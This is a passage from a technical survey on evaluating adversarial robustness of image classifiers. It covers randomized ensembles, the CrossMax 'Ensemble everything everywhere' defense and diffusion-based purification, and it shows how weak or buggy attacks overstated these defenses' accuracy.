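In the two-pixel game, ARC first uses the whole budget on the first pixel and fools the first classifier. It then moves to about (0.24, 0.97), which fools the second classifier instead, and correctly reports 50%.

For linear classifiers with two classes, ARC provably finds an adversarial example whenever every member is right on the clean image and some perturbation within the budget fools at least one of them. The proof doesn't promise the most damaging perturbation. These are the results for BAT, with a budget of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 elsewhere:

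| Dataset | First member alone, ARC | Ensemble, PGD on averaged loss | Ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 49.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 42.4% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.4% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet | 21.0% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

With four other network designs on CIFAR-10, ARC lowered the ensemble's accuracy by 14 to 15 points. Adding a random start and ten restarts to the older attack left accuracy at 63.0% on the CIFAR-10 ensemble in the table, slightly higher than without them. Restarts find perturbations with a higher average loss, but these may fool fewer members, as in the two-pixel game.

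Dbouk and Shanbhag concluded that the ensembles were less robust than adversarial training alone, but they compared ARC on the ensemble with PGD on the single network. When ARC attacks both, the ensemble trails by only one or two points on three datasets and leads by three on SVHN. The lead on SVHN is an error of the attack. The second member again had 0% accuracy there, so by the sum from the previous section, the ensemble's accuracy under attack can be at most about 49.2%, not the 52.0% found with ARC.

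ARC also lowered accuracy more than PGD did on ensembles of networks trained to differ from one another. When one of three DVERGE networks was picked at random with equal probability, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 43.4% under PGD on the averaged loss and 14.9% under ARC.

Perdomo and Singer show that finding the best perturbation against an ensemble that picks a model at random is NP-hard even for linear classifiers, but takes only polynomial time if the number of linear classifiers is fixed. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) also shows that the problem is NP-hard for linear classifiers. In *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers*, Gnecco-Heredia et al. (2023) found that existing attacks on such ensembles lacked at least one of two desirable properties, which they called effectiveness and maximality. They proposed the lattice climber attack, which has guarantees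 for binary linear classifiers.

If the ensemble has few members, an evaluator can also attack every subset of them jointly and keep the most damaging result for each image. This takes three attacks for two members and 15 for four. The single-member attacks would have revealed the SVHN error.

### When random choice beats the best member

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when randomizing between two classifiers helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be their error rates under the best attack on each. Let q be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either classifier but cannot fool both with one perturbation. Some random mixture beats the better classifier exactly when

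q > |η₁ − η₂|.

A fair coin toss is then the best choice, with an error rate of ½(η₁ + η₂ − q). In the opening game, all three quantities are 1, so the error rate is 50%. For a more realistic case, suppose two networks each have a 55% error rate and q is 10%. The coin toss then has a 50% error rate, five points lower than either network's.

BAT was very unlikely to meet this condition. Its CIFAR-10 members had error rates of about 58% and 100%, so q would have to exceed 42%. On nearly three quarters of the images where the attacker can fool the first network, it would have to be unable to fool both at once. Even then, the error rate could not fall below 50%. A 90/10 split also can't be the unique best choice for two classifiers. It looked best because the designers tuned the probabilities against a weak attack.

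With more members, sorted from most to least robust, the ensemble's error rate under attack can't fall below the smallest value of η_k/k, where η_k is the error rate of the kth member. Eight networks with 55% error rates could in theory get down to 6.9%, but only if the attacker could never fool two at once. In practice, perturbations that fool one network tend to fool others too. When Dbouk and Shanbhag drew at random from eight separately and adversarially trained networks, with an ℓ2 budget, robust accuracy rose by less than three percentage points. An ensemble that picks a member at random is never less robust than its worst member, which isn't guaranteed when raw scores are averaged.

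Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, extended the condition to any number of classifiers, including the infinitely many that result from adding random noise to an image or to a network's weights. For each image, they take the total probability of the members that an attacker can fool one at a time, and subtract the largest total probability that a single perturbation can fool. They call this difference the matching penny gap, after the game in which one player wins by matching the other's coin. Then

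error of the mixture = average error of its members − average gap.

The mixture beats its best member exactly when the average gap exceeds the difference between the members' average error and the best member's error. In the paper's most extreme example, every member has a 100% error rate under attack, but no single perturbation fools more than one of the infinitely many members, so the mixture's error rate is 0%.

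### Training for random selection

Dbouk and Shanbhag used their theory to design a training method called BARRE. The first member gets ordinary adversarial training. Each new member starts as a copy of the previous one and trains on adversarial examples computed against the whole ensemble, itself included. BAT's second network never trained on attacks against itself. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ARC gave these accuracies for ensembles of four or five networks:

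| Network | Single adversarially trained network | Random choice among separately trained networks | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 42.0% | 45.8% | 47.4% |
| MobileNetV1 | 46.2% | 49.6% | 49.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 48.7% | 51.4% | 52.1% |

Most of the gain comes from drawing at random among ordinary adversarially trained networks, and BARRE adds another 0.3 to 1.6 points. With four members, BARRE came within 0.1 points of MRBoost, a method that trains an ensemble to average its outputs. BARRE needed a quarter of the computation per image, but it still has to store all four networks.

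These gains are more believable than BAT's because every member is somewhat robust and the evaluation used a suitable attack. But ARC's overestimate on SVHN was about as large as some of the gains, so an evaluator should repeat the comparison with subset attacks and the lattice climber. The scores are also based on only one try per image, which favors random defenses.

### When a fixed classifier can do as well

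With only two classes, a defender never needs randomness for robustness. Let h(x) be the probability that the mixture answers "plus". Gnecco Heredia and colleagues considered fixed classifiers that answer "plus" when h(x) exceeds a threshold t. They proved that, under attack, the mixture's error is at least the average error of these classifiers over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with equality for a finite ensemble, so at least one threshold does as well as the mixture.

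In the opening game, a threshold below one half means answering "plus" if either classifier does, which is correct for every x. A higher threshold requires both to answer "plus", which the attacker can always prevent. The two rules score 100% and 0% on this image, which average to the coin toss's 50%. The first rule will do worse on images of the other class, but over the whole dataset one of the two rules must do at least as well as the coin toss. However, the fixed rule has to run every member, so it loses the random ensemble's saving in computation.

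The result fails with three or more classes. Take three images from three different classes, and suppose the attacker can move any two of them to a common point but can't bring all three together. A fixed classifier must give one answer at each common point. If it classifies one image correctly at both of that image's common points, it misclassifies each of the other two at one of them, so its robust accuracy is at most 33%. A random classifier can choose each of the two images' classes half the time at each common point, which gives a robust accuracy of 50% on all three images. This can't happen with two classes, because two of the three images would share a class and wouldn't conflict.

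Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, constructed several data distributions on which randomizing significantly lowers the best achievable error. They identified three structural conditions that the data must meet for randomization to help. The theory allows for such an advantage on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but BARRE's random ensembles have so far only matched MRBoost's fixed ones.

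## A full evaluation, step by step: "Ensemble everything everywhere"

When a defense is both random and an ensemble, the evaluator must handle noisy gradients and conflicting members in the same attack. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed such a defense, which seemed to match the best adversarially trained networks without adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues re-evaluated it in a paper first released as *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) and revised in February 2025. The first version had a serious error in the attack code.

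### The design

The defense makes four copies of a 32-by-32 image, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side. It adds random noise to each copy, shifts it by up to three pixels, slightly changes its contrast and color, and enlarges it back to full size. The network receives all four copies at once, as an input with 12 color channels instead of three. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from the small, involuntary eye movements that constantly shift the image on a person's retina.

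"Ensemble everything everywhere" used as its main network a ResNet-152 pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. The researchers replaced its first and last layers and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 or on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They then trained a linear classifier on the output of each intermediate layer, so a single network produces dozens of predictions.

These extra classifiers use a pattern that Fort and Lakshminarayanan found in an ordinary ResNet-152. Attacking its final output fooled only the classifiers on the last few layers. Attacks on early, middle or late layers likewise mainly affected layers in the same part of the network. But an attacker can target all the layers together, and low transfer between members did not protect the DVERGE ensembles from a joint attack.

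### How CrossMax combines the predictions

If an ensemble averages its members' raw scores, an attacker can win by pushing one member to an extreme score. Fort and Lakshminarayanan designed a rule called CrossMax to prevent this, with inspiration from Vickrey auctions, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. It has four steps:

1. From each member's scores, subtract that member's highest score.
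2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any member now gives that class.
3. For each class, take the median of the members' scores. When the members are layers of one network, take a high-ranking score instead, such as the third highest, because early layers are less accurate.
4. Choose the class with the highest result.

Here is a small example with three layers and a picture of a cat. An attacker has pushed layer 3 strongly toward "dog".

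| | Cat, raw | Dog, raw | Truck, raw | Cat, adjusted | Dog, adjusted | Truck, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Layer 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| Layer 3 | 1 | 12 | 0 | −11 | 0 | −9 |
| Average | 3.3 | 5.3 | 0.7 | | | |
| Median | | | | 0 | −2 | −1 |

The average picks "dog", but CrossMax picks "cat". To change the answer to "dog", the attacker has to fool a second layer.

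The example also shows how CrossMax can mask gradients. Two layers prefer "cat", so the final score for "cat" is exactly 0 and stays there under any small change to the image, which makes its gradient zero. The final score for "dog" comes from layer 1 alone, so raising layer 2's dog score from −3 to −2.1 doesn't change it. The deciding member keeps changing, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan described as a cat-and-mouse game for the attacker. This makes adversarial examples harder to find, but doesn't necessarily reduce their number.

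### Why the defense was credible

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested several versions with AutoAttack for random models, at a budget of 8/255:

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Network with four resolutions, no CrossMax | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| Layer classifiers combined by CrossMax | 53.1% | 46.3% |
| Three such systems combined | 71.9% | 48.2% |
| Three systems, with light adversarial training | 78.1% | 51.3% |
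| Best model on RobustBench at the time | 73.7% | 42.7% |

RobustBench doesn't accept randomized defenses, so the comparison with its top-ranked defense was unofficial. The defense's CIFAR-10 results also came from only 128 images, which gives a standard error of about four percentage points.

The paper's reported 48.2% accuracy for the three combined systems on CIFAR-100 also calls for caution. Accuracy had fallen to 37.3% by the end of AutoAttack's run, and the 48.2% apparently comes from running the attacked images through the defense again. If so, about 11 percentage points of AutoAttack's successes depended on a lucky random draw.

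Attacks on ordinary networks usually look like noise, but when Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a plain gray image and followed the defended network's gradient toward "apple" for 400 steps, the result looked like an apple. With perturbations of up to 128/255, the same method turned an image of a pear into one of two apples. Fort and Lakshminarayanan hypothesized that a model is robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people. Zhang and colleagues thought these images were perhaps more convincing than the accuracy figures.

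However, another experiment in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's paper weakens this argument. They attacked ordinary ImageNet classifiers, building each perturbation from pieces at many resolutions and adding noise and random shifts during the attack. The results again resembled the target classes, even though these classifiers had no defense. Recognizable perturbations can therefore come from the attack's noise, shifts and resolutions. The perturbation budget for the pear was also 16 times the one in the robustness tests, so the picture is weak evidence about smaller perturbations.

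Fort and Lakshminarayanan also checked for gradient masking by replacing the last part of CrossMax with an average. In a CIFAR-100 model with light adversarial training, accuracy under attack fell from 57.8% to 39.1%. They argued that accidental masking would have caused a much larger drop. But they attacked each version separately, and both still included the noise. It would have been better to compute perturbations on the averaging version and test them on CrossMax.

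Keller Jordan ran this kind of check on CrossMax alone in *Evaluate-CrossMax-Ensemble*, using ten separately trained networks. CrossMax had 77.8% accuracy against PGD computed through CrossMax. Perturbations computed on the plain average of the same networks reduced accuracy to 2.2% for CrossMax and 2.4% for the plain average. The plain average had 78.4% accuracy on the perturbations computed through CrossMax, so CrossMax had mostly prevented PGD from finding effective perturbations.

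### Looking at the loss surface

Zhang and colleagues began by examining whether the defense's gradients were useful. One way is to plot the loss around an image. The evaluator chooses two directions u and v, such as the sign of the gradient and a random pattern, and computes

L(x + a·u + b·v, y)

for many values of a and b. If the surface is smooth, the gradient at one point is a good guide to the loss nearby. The plots for this defense had many spikes, a sign that PGD's small steps would often go the wrong way.

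Spikes can come from the random draws, which change from point to point, or from CrossMax switching between layers. An evaluator can tell these causes apart by making one plot with fresh draws at each point and another with the same draws at every point.

### Planting adversarial examples

A plot can suggest that an attack is weak, but a test with known answers gives more direct evidence. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed changing a defense so that every tested image definitely has an adversarial example, then checking whether the attack finds one. For each image, the test works like this:

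1. Draw random points around the image, some well inside the perturbation budget and others exactly at its edge.
2. Run all of them through the defended network, up to but not including its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer to put the original image and the inner points in one class and the edge points in another. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Rescale the new layer so that its scores cover the same range as the original's, because very large or small scores can break an attack.
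5. Run the original attack on the modified network. Each edge point is a valid adversarial example, so a failure means that the attack missed one.
6. Try a similar number of random perturbations. If they succeed about as often as the attack, the test is too easy or the attack is poor.

The evaluator can make the test harder by using more inner points, planting fewer edge points, or moving the decision boundary closer to those points. Zimmermann and colleagues recommended starting with a very hard test and easing it until the attack reaches the pass mark, a 95% success rate. If the attack can't reach that rate at any setting, it fails the test.

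Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defenses, and 11 failed. In one failed evaluation, the attack found a planted example for only 4% of images. Its code had left the normalization layers in training mode, which changed the network during the attack. After they corrected this and increased the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted example. It also reduced the real defense's accuracy from a reported 60.15% to at most 1%.

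Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for a sound evaluation, since two flawed evaluations passed. In one, random perturbations succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. In the other, the attack pushed images away from the network's predicted label instead of the correct one, which sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. This flaw didn't show up in the test because the modified network classifies every original image correctly, so the two labels are the same.

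When Zhang and colleagues ran the test on "Ensemble everything everywhere", the original attack found only 60% of the planted examples, far below the pass mark. The attack's failure to find an adversarial example in the real defense was therefore weak evidence that none existed. But the evaluator can't use the 60% to correct the reported accuracy, because real adversarial examples may be easier or harder to find than planted ones. For a randomized defense, the evaluator should also confirm that the planted examples remain adversarial under new draws of the defense's randomness.

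### Strengthening the attack

Zhang and colleagues then strengthened the attack in stages. These are the results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | −7.8 points |
| Transfer from a version that averages instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | −21.4 |
| EOT added | 27.5% | −5.1 |
| More steps and a different loss | 11.3% | −16.2 |
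| Best results from two teams | 10.9% | −0.4 |

**Long PGD runs** avoid AutoAttack's early stopping and its premature cuts in step size.

**Transferring from the averaging version** removes CrossMax from the gradient computation, so every layer contributes to each step. The perturbations are still evaluated on the complete defense. They did much more damage to it than PGD run directly on it, which is another sign of gradient masking.

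**EOT** averages out the noise, shifts and color changes, much as averaging over deletions did for ME-Net. The gain was modest, perhaps because hundreds of PGD steps had already canceled some of the noise. The two drops might also have been different if Zhang and colleagues had added EOT before removing CrossMax.

**More steps and a new loss** address weaknesses in the search that remain after the gradients improve. An evaluator who stopped after adding EOT would have reported 27.5%, more than double the final figure. The tuned image-transformation defense from Sitawarin and colleagues' work had the same problem on a larger scale.

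Combining the two teams' results helped by only 0.4 points, much less than the standard deviation of 2.4 points between runs. This suggests that both teams' attacks mostly broke the same images, although attacks that share a weakness would also break the same images.

On CIFAR-100, the revised evaluation reduced accuracy from 48% to 14%. Both final figures are far below those of the adversarially trained models that the defense had appeared to match.

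### The error in the first version

In November 2024, the first version of the re-evaluation had reported accuracy close to zero. Fort tried to reproduce the attack with his own code, got inconsistent results, and found the reason in Zhang and colleagues' repository. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) explains that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds. Each round limited its changes to 8/255, but measured them from the previous round's output instead of the original image.

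If x_0 is the original image and x_n is the result of round n, the code enforced

‖x_n − x_{n−1}‖∞ ≤ ε,

which only guarantees that ‖x_n − x_0‖∞ ≤ nε. After 20 rounds, a perturbation could reach 160/255. When Fort ran the code, he measured 8/255 after one round, about 15.8/255 after two, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. One of the finished images had a perturbation of 83/255, which anyone could see.

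The PGD function itself was correct. It limited the perturbation relative to whatever image it received as the original, but the code around it passed it the wrong image. Testing the function alone would not have revealed the mistake.

Zhang confirmed the error by email on December 10, 2024, and Tramèr, the paper's senior author, acknowledged it publicly two days later. The revised paper used corrected attacks and recommended the separate checking script described earlier. For images stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255, the script only has to confirm that no value differs from the original by more than 8. This check would have rejected images from the second round onward.

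### Errors that weaken an attack

A checking script works because anyone can verify an adversarial example. The script can't detect that an attack is too weak, because the images saved from such an attack are within the limit and the defense classifies them correctly.

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) describes several errors of this kind in SABRE, which alters an image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. The SABRE paper reported that attacks succeeded only 11% of the time on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. It also reported about 93% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which is impossible because that budget lets an attacker turn any image solid gray. On a speech dataset, accuracy was suspiciously higher under 20-step PGD (95.7%) than without an attack (83.6%).

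The cause was an unnecessary use of BPDA. SABRE's processing step had a useful gradient, but the evaluation code replaced it with the gradient of the identity function. Carlini changed one line to restore the real gradient, and accuracy fell to 0%.

The designers released three revised versions, each with a new problem:

- The second version added a rounding function whose gradient pointed the wrong way almost everywhere. BPDA was now necessary, and with it the attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image, on a model that Carlini had trained with the published code.
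- The third rounded the network's inputs to eight levels, which made the gradient zero, and appeared to be about 90% accurate under attack. Carlini left out the rounding while computing perturbations but restored it for scoring. Accuracy was 0%.
- In the fourth, PGD raised accuracy to 100%. Carlini reversed the direction of its steps, and accuracy fell to 4%.

The published paper included the impossible result at a budget of 0.5, so a reader could have spotted a problem without running any code. For subtler errors, the planted-example test is more useful than a checking script because it measures what the attack fails to find.

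### What Fort accepts and disputes

Fort accepted that properly limited adaptive attacks weaken the defense somewhat, but maintained that its robustness was "non-trivial". He also objected that Zhang and colleagues had attacked a simple version from a public demo notebook. In a preliminary test of a stronger version, which used all 54 layers of a ResNet-152, he measured more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100.

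Fort published this response in January 2025, before the revised re-evaluation, so he was comparing against the original near-zero figure, not 14%. The two tests used different models and attacks, and the stronger version may well be somewhat more robust. But an accuracy only a little above 20% would be less than half of the 46% to 48% first reported for the versions without adversarial training. The 20% figure is also preliminary and comes from one set of attacks, so it is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

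His other objection is about what should count as a successful attack. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed two CIFAR-100 images perturbed by at most 8/255. The model had mistaken a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. Given a short list of classes, most of the audience made the same mistakes. Fort argued that if an attack also changes what people see, it may not reveal a fault in the model.

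That could be right for some images, since CIFAR-100 pictures are tiny and some are ambiguous even before an attack. But two chosen examples and a short list of answers can't show how often this happens. A proper test would use a random sample of successful attacks, showing people either the original or the altered image without telling them which, and letting them choose from all 100 classes. If the alterations often changed people's answers, evaluators would have to exclude those images for every defense, including the adversarially trained models in the comparison, whose scores might rise too.

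## Testing purification with diffusion models

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which adds noise to an image, uses a diffusion model to remove it in many small steps, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. (An earlier purifier by Yoon and colleagues used a similar network without this full cycle of adding and removing noise.)

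### Adding noise and removing it

The first step mixes the attacked image x_a with Gaussian noise ε:

x(t*) = √α · x_a + √(1 − α) · ε.

The defender chooses the noise time t*, and α falls from 1 toward 0 as t* rises. The model then works backward from t* to 0, following

dx = −½ β(t) · [x + 2s(x, t)] dt + √β(t) dw.

Here dt is a small negative time step, β(t) sets the noise level at time t, and dw is fresh random noise. The network s estimates the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure takes 100 of these steps.

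At that setting, α is about 0.90 and the added noise has a standard deviation of about 40 brightness levels, five times the usual perturbation budget of 8. The noise is meant to mask the perturbation. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together as noise increases. But too much noise destroys the content the classifier needs.

Adding noise to an adversarial image doesn't erase the perturbation. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 443. The noise has a standard deviation of about 40 along the perturbation's direction, so the perturbation is about ten times larger in that direction. Whether it survives depends on how the denoising network processes it.

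A one-variable example from Nie and colleagues shows what a perfect denoiser would do. If clean data are normally distributed with variance v, the share of a small change that survives purification is

vα / (1 − α + vα).

With α = 0.90, 90% of a change survives purification if v is 1, but only 8% survives if v is 0.01. Purification therefore removes most of a change in directions where clean images hardly vary and keeps most of it in directions where they vary a lot, so a good attack concentrates on the latter.

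### DiffPure's first results

On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure reached 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack with 20 EOT samples. The best adversarially trained network of the same design, without extra training data, reached 65.24%. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure with a ResNet-50 reached 40.93%, and adversarial training reached 37.89%. DiffPure also works with an existing classifier and needs no training on any particular kind of attack.

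In one of their own experiments, replacing the random denoising steps with an equivalent deterministic process lowered accuracy under attack from 70.64% to 39.86%. This is a reason for caution, because the 31-point difference could mean either that the randomness made the defense more robust or that it kept the attack from finding adversarial examples that existed.

### The computation an attacker needs

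Ordinary backpropagation must store the internal values of every denoising step in memory. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) could fit only 20 steps into 40 GB of memory.

Diffusion purification is also slow to test. Nie and colleagues took 10.56 seconds to classify one CIFAR-10 image with DiffPure, about 190 times as long as the 0.055 seconds it took without it. An attack with 200 steps and 20 draws per step needs 4,000 purifications per image. Running them one at a time at that speed would take almost 12 hours, not counting the time to compute gradients.

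### Four ways to get gradients

The option that needs the least compute is BPDA, which computes the gradient as if purification did nothing. DiffPure's output looks like its input, but its derivative is far from that of the identity function. In the one-variable example, the true slope is 0.90 in one case and 0.08 in the other, while BPDA uses 1 in both. The attack then uses much of its allowed perturbation on changes that the purifier will remove.

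Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation that retraces the purification from output to input. It needs little memory because it reconstructs the intermediate images instead of storing them. But numerical errors can make the reconstructed path drift from the real one, which makes the gradient slightly wrong. Nie and colleagues checked the method on the one-variable example, where the error shrank with the step size, but this is little evidence of how large the error is in a large network.

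Lee and Kim proposed a surrogate process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. Attackers can backpropagate through these steps directly, but the gradient they get is for a different purifier. Using more surrogate steps usually strengthened the attack a little, but sometimes weakened it at a high noise level.

Checkpointing gives the exact gradient. The attacker runs the purifier once and saves only the image after each step. Then, starting from the last step, the attacker reloads one saved image, recomputes that step, and applies the chain rule:

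∂L/∂x_{t+1} = (∂x_t/∂x_{t+1})ᵀ · ∂L/∂x_t.

The attacker can then discard that step's internal values before moving to the next. This needs memory for only one step at a time, plus the saved images, but the attacker has to run the purifier a second time. The gradient is exact only if the recomputed steps match the original ones.

### Better gradients, still one try

Lee and Kim compared these gradients on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Their main attack was PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws per step. They also tested GDMP, a purifier that uses the original input to guide the denoising:

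| Gradient | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.45% | 75.59% |
| Adjoint | 74.38% | not tested |
| Surrogate | 46.84% | 24.06% |

BPDA also failed to show that guidance makes GDMP much weaker. Under BPDA, GDMP scored between 74% and 76% without guidance and with each of two kinds of guidance. With surrogate gradients, it scored 38.4% without guidance, and 24.1% and 6.9% with the two kinds.

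DiffPure kept 63.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost 17 points more than under PGD. Lee and Kim therefore recommended PGD with EOT, using exact gradients when there is enough memory and surrogate gradients otherwise.

*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) used checkpointing and added a second loss that pushes the partly denoised image at each noise level away from the noisy image at the same level. This loss gives the attack a signal that doesn't have to pass through the whole purification chain. The attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88% on CIFAR-10 and 28.13% on ImageNet.

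Others got similar results on CIFAR-10 without the second loss. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a different purifier, re-tests DiffPure using PGD with checkpointing and many EOT samples, and reports 45.83% accuracy. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) measured 48.05% with only ten attack steps. The four estimates come from different gradients and attacks but lie within about two points of one another, so the original evaluation had overstated single-try accuracy by more than 20 points.

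Most of the 31-point effect of random denoising in the first evaluation probably came from the weak attack. In *ADBM*, DiffPure scored 41.21% with DDIM, a standard denoising method that adds no fresh noise, only 4.6 points below the random version.

### Draws that pull in different directions

In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues lowered the single-try figure further by changing how the attack averages its gradients. When random draws have different weaknesses, the average gradient can lead to a perturbation that exploits none of them, as with randomized ensembles.

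Their attack, presented at NeurIPS 2024, looks for the largest group of draws that share a weakness. At each step, it does the following:

1. Purify the image ten times, and record each draw's loss L_i and the gradient g_i at the purified image.
2. Find one change Δ that would fool as many draws as possible, by maximizing the sum of σ(L_i + Δ·g_i), where σ maps a loss to a probability of error.
3. Average the gradients, using those probabilities as weights, so that draws the shared change can't fool count for little.
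4. Send the average back through one representative purification instead of all ten.

The last shortcut reduces computing time by a factor of about ten. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a larger classifier than in the tests above, DiffPure had 52.73% average accuracy under PGD and 42.54% under DiffHammer. Backpropagating through all ten purifications lowered average accuracy under DiffHammer by 3.5 points, to about 39%.

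### Ten tries instead of one

Wang and colleagues also counted how many images DiffPure classified correctly in all of ten tries:

| Attack on DiffPure | Average of single tries | Correct in all ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.98% | 76.56% |
| PGD | 52.73% | 31.05% |
| DiffHammer | 42.54% | 22.66% |

Switching from PGD to DiffHammer lowers the single-try score by 10 points. Requiring ten correct answers lowers the score by another 20. Even without an attack, this requirement lowers the score by 14 points because DiffPure sometimes damages a clean image.

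Kassis and colleagues found that earlier checkpointing code had also produced inaccurate gradients, for several reasons:

- Standard attack software purified the EOT samples one at a time, which was so slow that evaluators used too few.
- Rounding made some programs recompute a denoising step at a slightly different time from the original.
- The gradient of a guided purifier such as GDMP also has to pass through the guidance, which the code ignored.
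- DiffHammer's code used a faulty version of Lee and Kim's surrogate gradient.

Failing to reproduce the random noise matters less for DiffPure. Each step adds its noise after the network has processed the saved image, so the derivative doesn't depend on that noise. In a guided purifier, the guidance may depend on the noise, so failing to reproduce it could matter more.

With their own code, Kassis and colleagues repeated the ten-try test on 256 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. They also tested a version of each defense that purifies the image ten times and takes a majority vote:

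| Attack | DiffPure, all ten correct | DiffPure, majority vote | GDMP, all ten correct | GDMP, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| AutoAttack | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| DiffAttack | 15.63% | 39.45% | 3.91% | 14.45% |
| DiffHammer | 10.16% | 38.28% | 7.81% | 25.39% |

For DiffPure, the corrected code lowered the ten-try score under DiffHammer from 22.66% to 10.16%. Kassis and colleagues concluded that the special attacks add nothing once the gradients are correct. The majority-vote results mostly support this conclusion, since DiffHammer gained only three images on DiffPure and did clearly worse on GDMP. Kassis and colleagues attributed the differences in the ten-try columns to noise, but DiffHammer's seven-point lead over AutoAttack on DiffPure is large for a sample of 256 images.

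The ten-try scores are also harsh because the attacker can get many more than ten tries. Kassis and colleagues tested ten purifications at every attack step and stopped at the first error, so an image could go through 1,000 purifications over 100 steps. If each purification had a 1% chance of error, the image would almost certainly count as broken, even though submitting the finished image ten times would fool the defense only about 10% of the time. Scoring each final image on ten new random purifications would be fairer.

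Under these attacks, DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy is 38% to 39%, close to the best single-try estimate of about 39%. But ten purifications per answer take about 1,900 times as much computation as the classifier alone.

### A purifier that starts from pure noise

Missing guidance gradients were most damaging to the evaluation of MimicDiffusion. This defense generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process, so an attacker can affect the result only through the guidance. Because the guidance is itself a gradient, attacking it requires second derivatives, which standard software leaves out by default.

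The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.67% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing derivatives and measured 25.78% under majority vote, lower than DiffPure's. Accuracy fell to 2.73% when they counted any error among 128 purifications of an image as a successful attack.

### Attacks without a pixel budget

Kassis and colleagues then designed an attack that spreads smooth changes across neighboring pixels. It passes the image through a chain of filters whose weights can be adjusted separately for each pixel. The attack limits LPIPS to 0.05 instead of using an ℓ∞ budget. LPIPS uses a neural network's features to measure how different two images look.

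This attack reduced the accuracy of DiffPure to about 3% on CIFAR-10, with a majority vote over 128 purifications, and to 0% on ImageNet, where memory allowed only eight purifications per vote. The one-variable example suggests that this happens because a denoiser has to preserve the smooth, large-scale patterns in which natural images vary a lot. Images vary this way because neighboring pixels in photographs tend to be similar.

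These results are not comparable with accuracy at 8/255, because the attack is allowed to change individual pixels by more than that. They also don't show that adversarial training does better. DiffPure with an adversarially trained classifier kept only 0.78% accuracy under the same attack.

### Compared with adversarial training

At the usual ℓ∞ budgets, adversarial training is much more robust than DiffPure. In Lee and Kim's tests on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network of the same design had 66.01% accuracy under PGD, compared with DiffPure's 46.84%, though DiffPure was 2.6 points more accurate on clean images. On ImageNet, Kang and colleagues measured 28.13% robust accuracy for DiffPure, almost ten points below that of the adversarially trained ResNet-50 that DiffPure had originally beaten.

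Putting DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier usually makes it less robust. Nie and colleagues had reported a gain from this combination, but Lee and Kim found that it reduced one such classifier's accuracy under attack from 69.03% to 58.24%, and to 52.97% with more noise. Wang and colleagues found that single-try accuracy fell from 60.0% to 51.8% for one classifier and from 53.1% to 49.3% for another. These classifiers were trained on adversarially perturbed images, but purification alters images in a different way.

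Purification may still have an advantage against unfamiliar attacks. Nie and colleagues tested StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness. Under this attack, a network adversarially trained for ℓ∞ attacks kept 4.8% accuracy, while DiffPure kept 55.0%. The 55.0% figure comes from the same early evaluation as the 70.64%, so it may also be far too high.

### What defenders have tried since

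Lee and Kim's own defense purifies each image eight times in a row, with less noise in the early rounds, and combines ten such runs. Its accuracy under attack was 55.82% on CIFAR-10, nine points above DiffPure but ten below adversarial training. On ImageNet it was 42.15%, three points above the best adversarially trained network they tested. Both attacks used surrogate gradients, and the ImageNet attack took only 20 steps, so a checkpointed attack might lower both accuracies.

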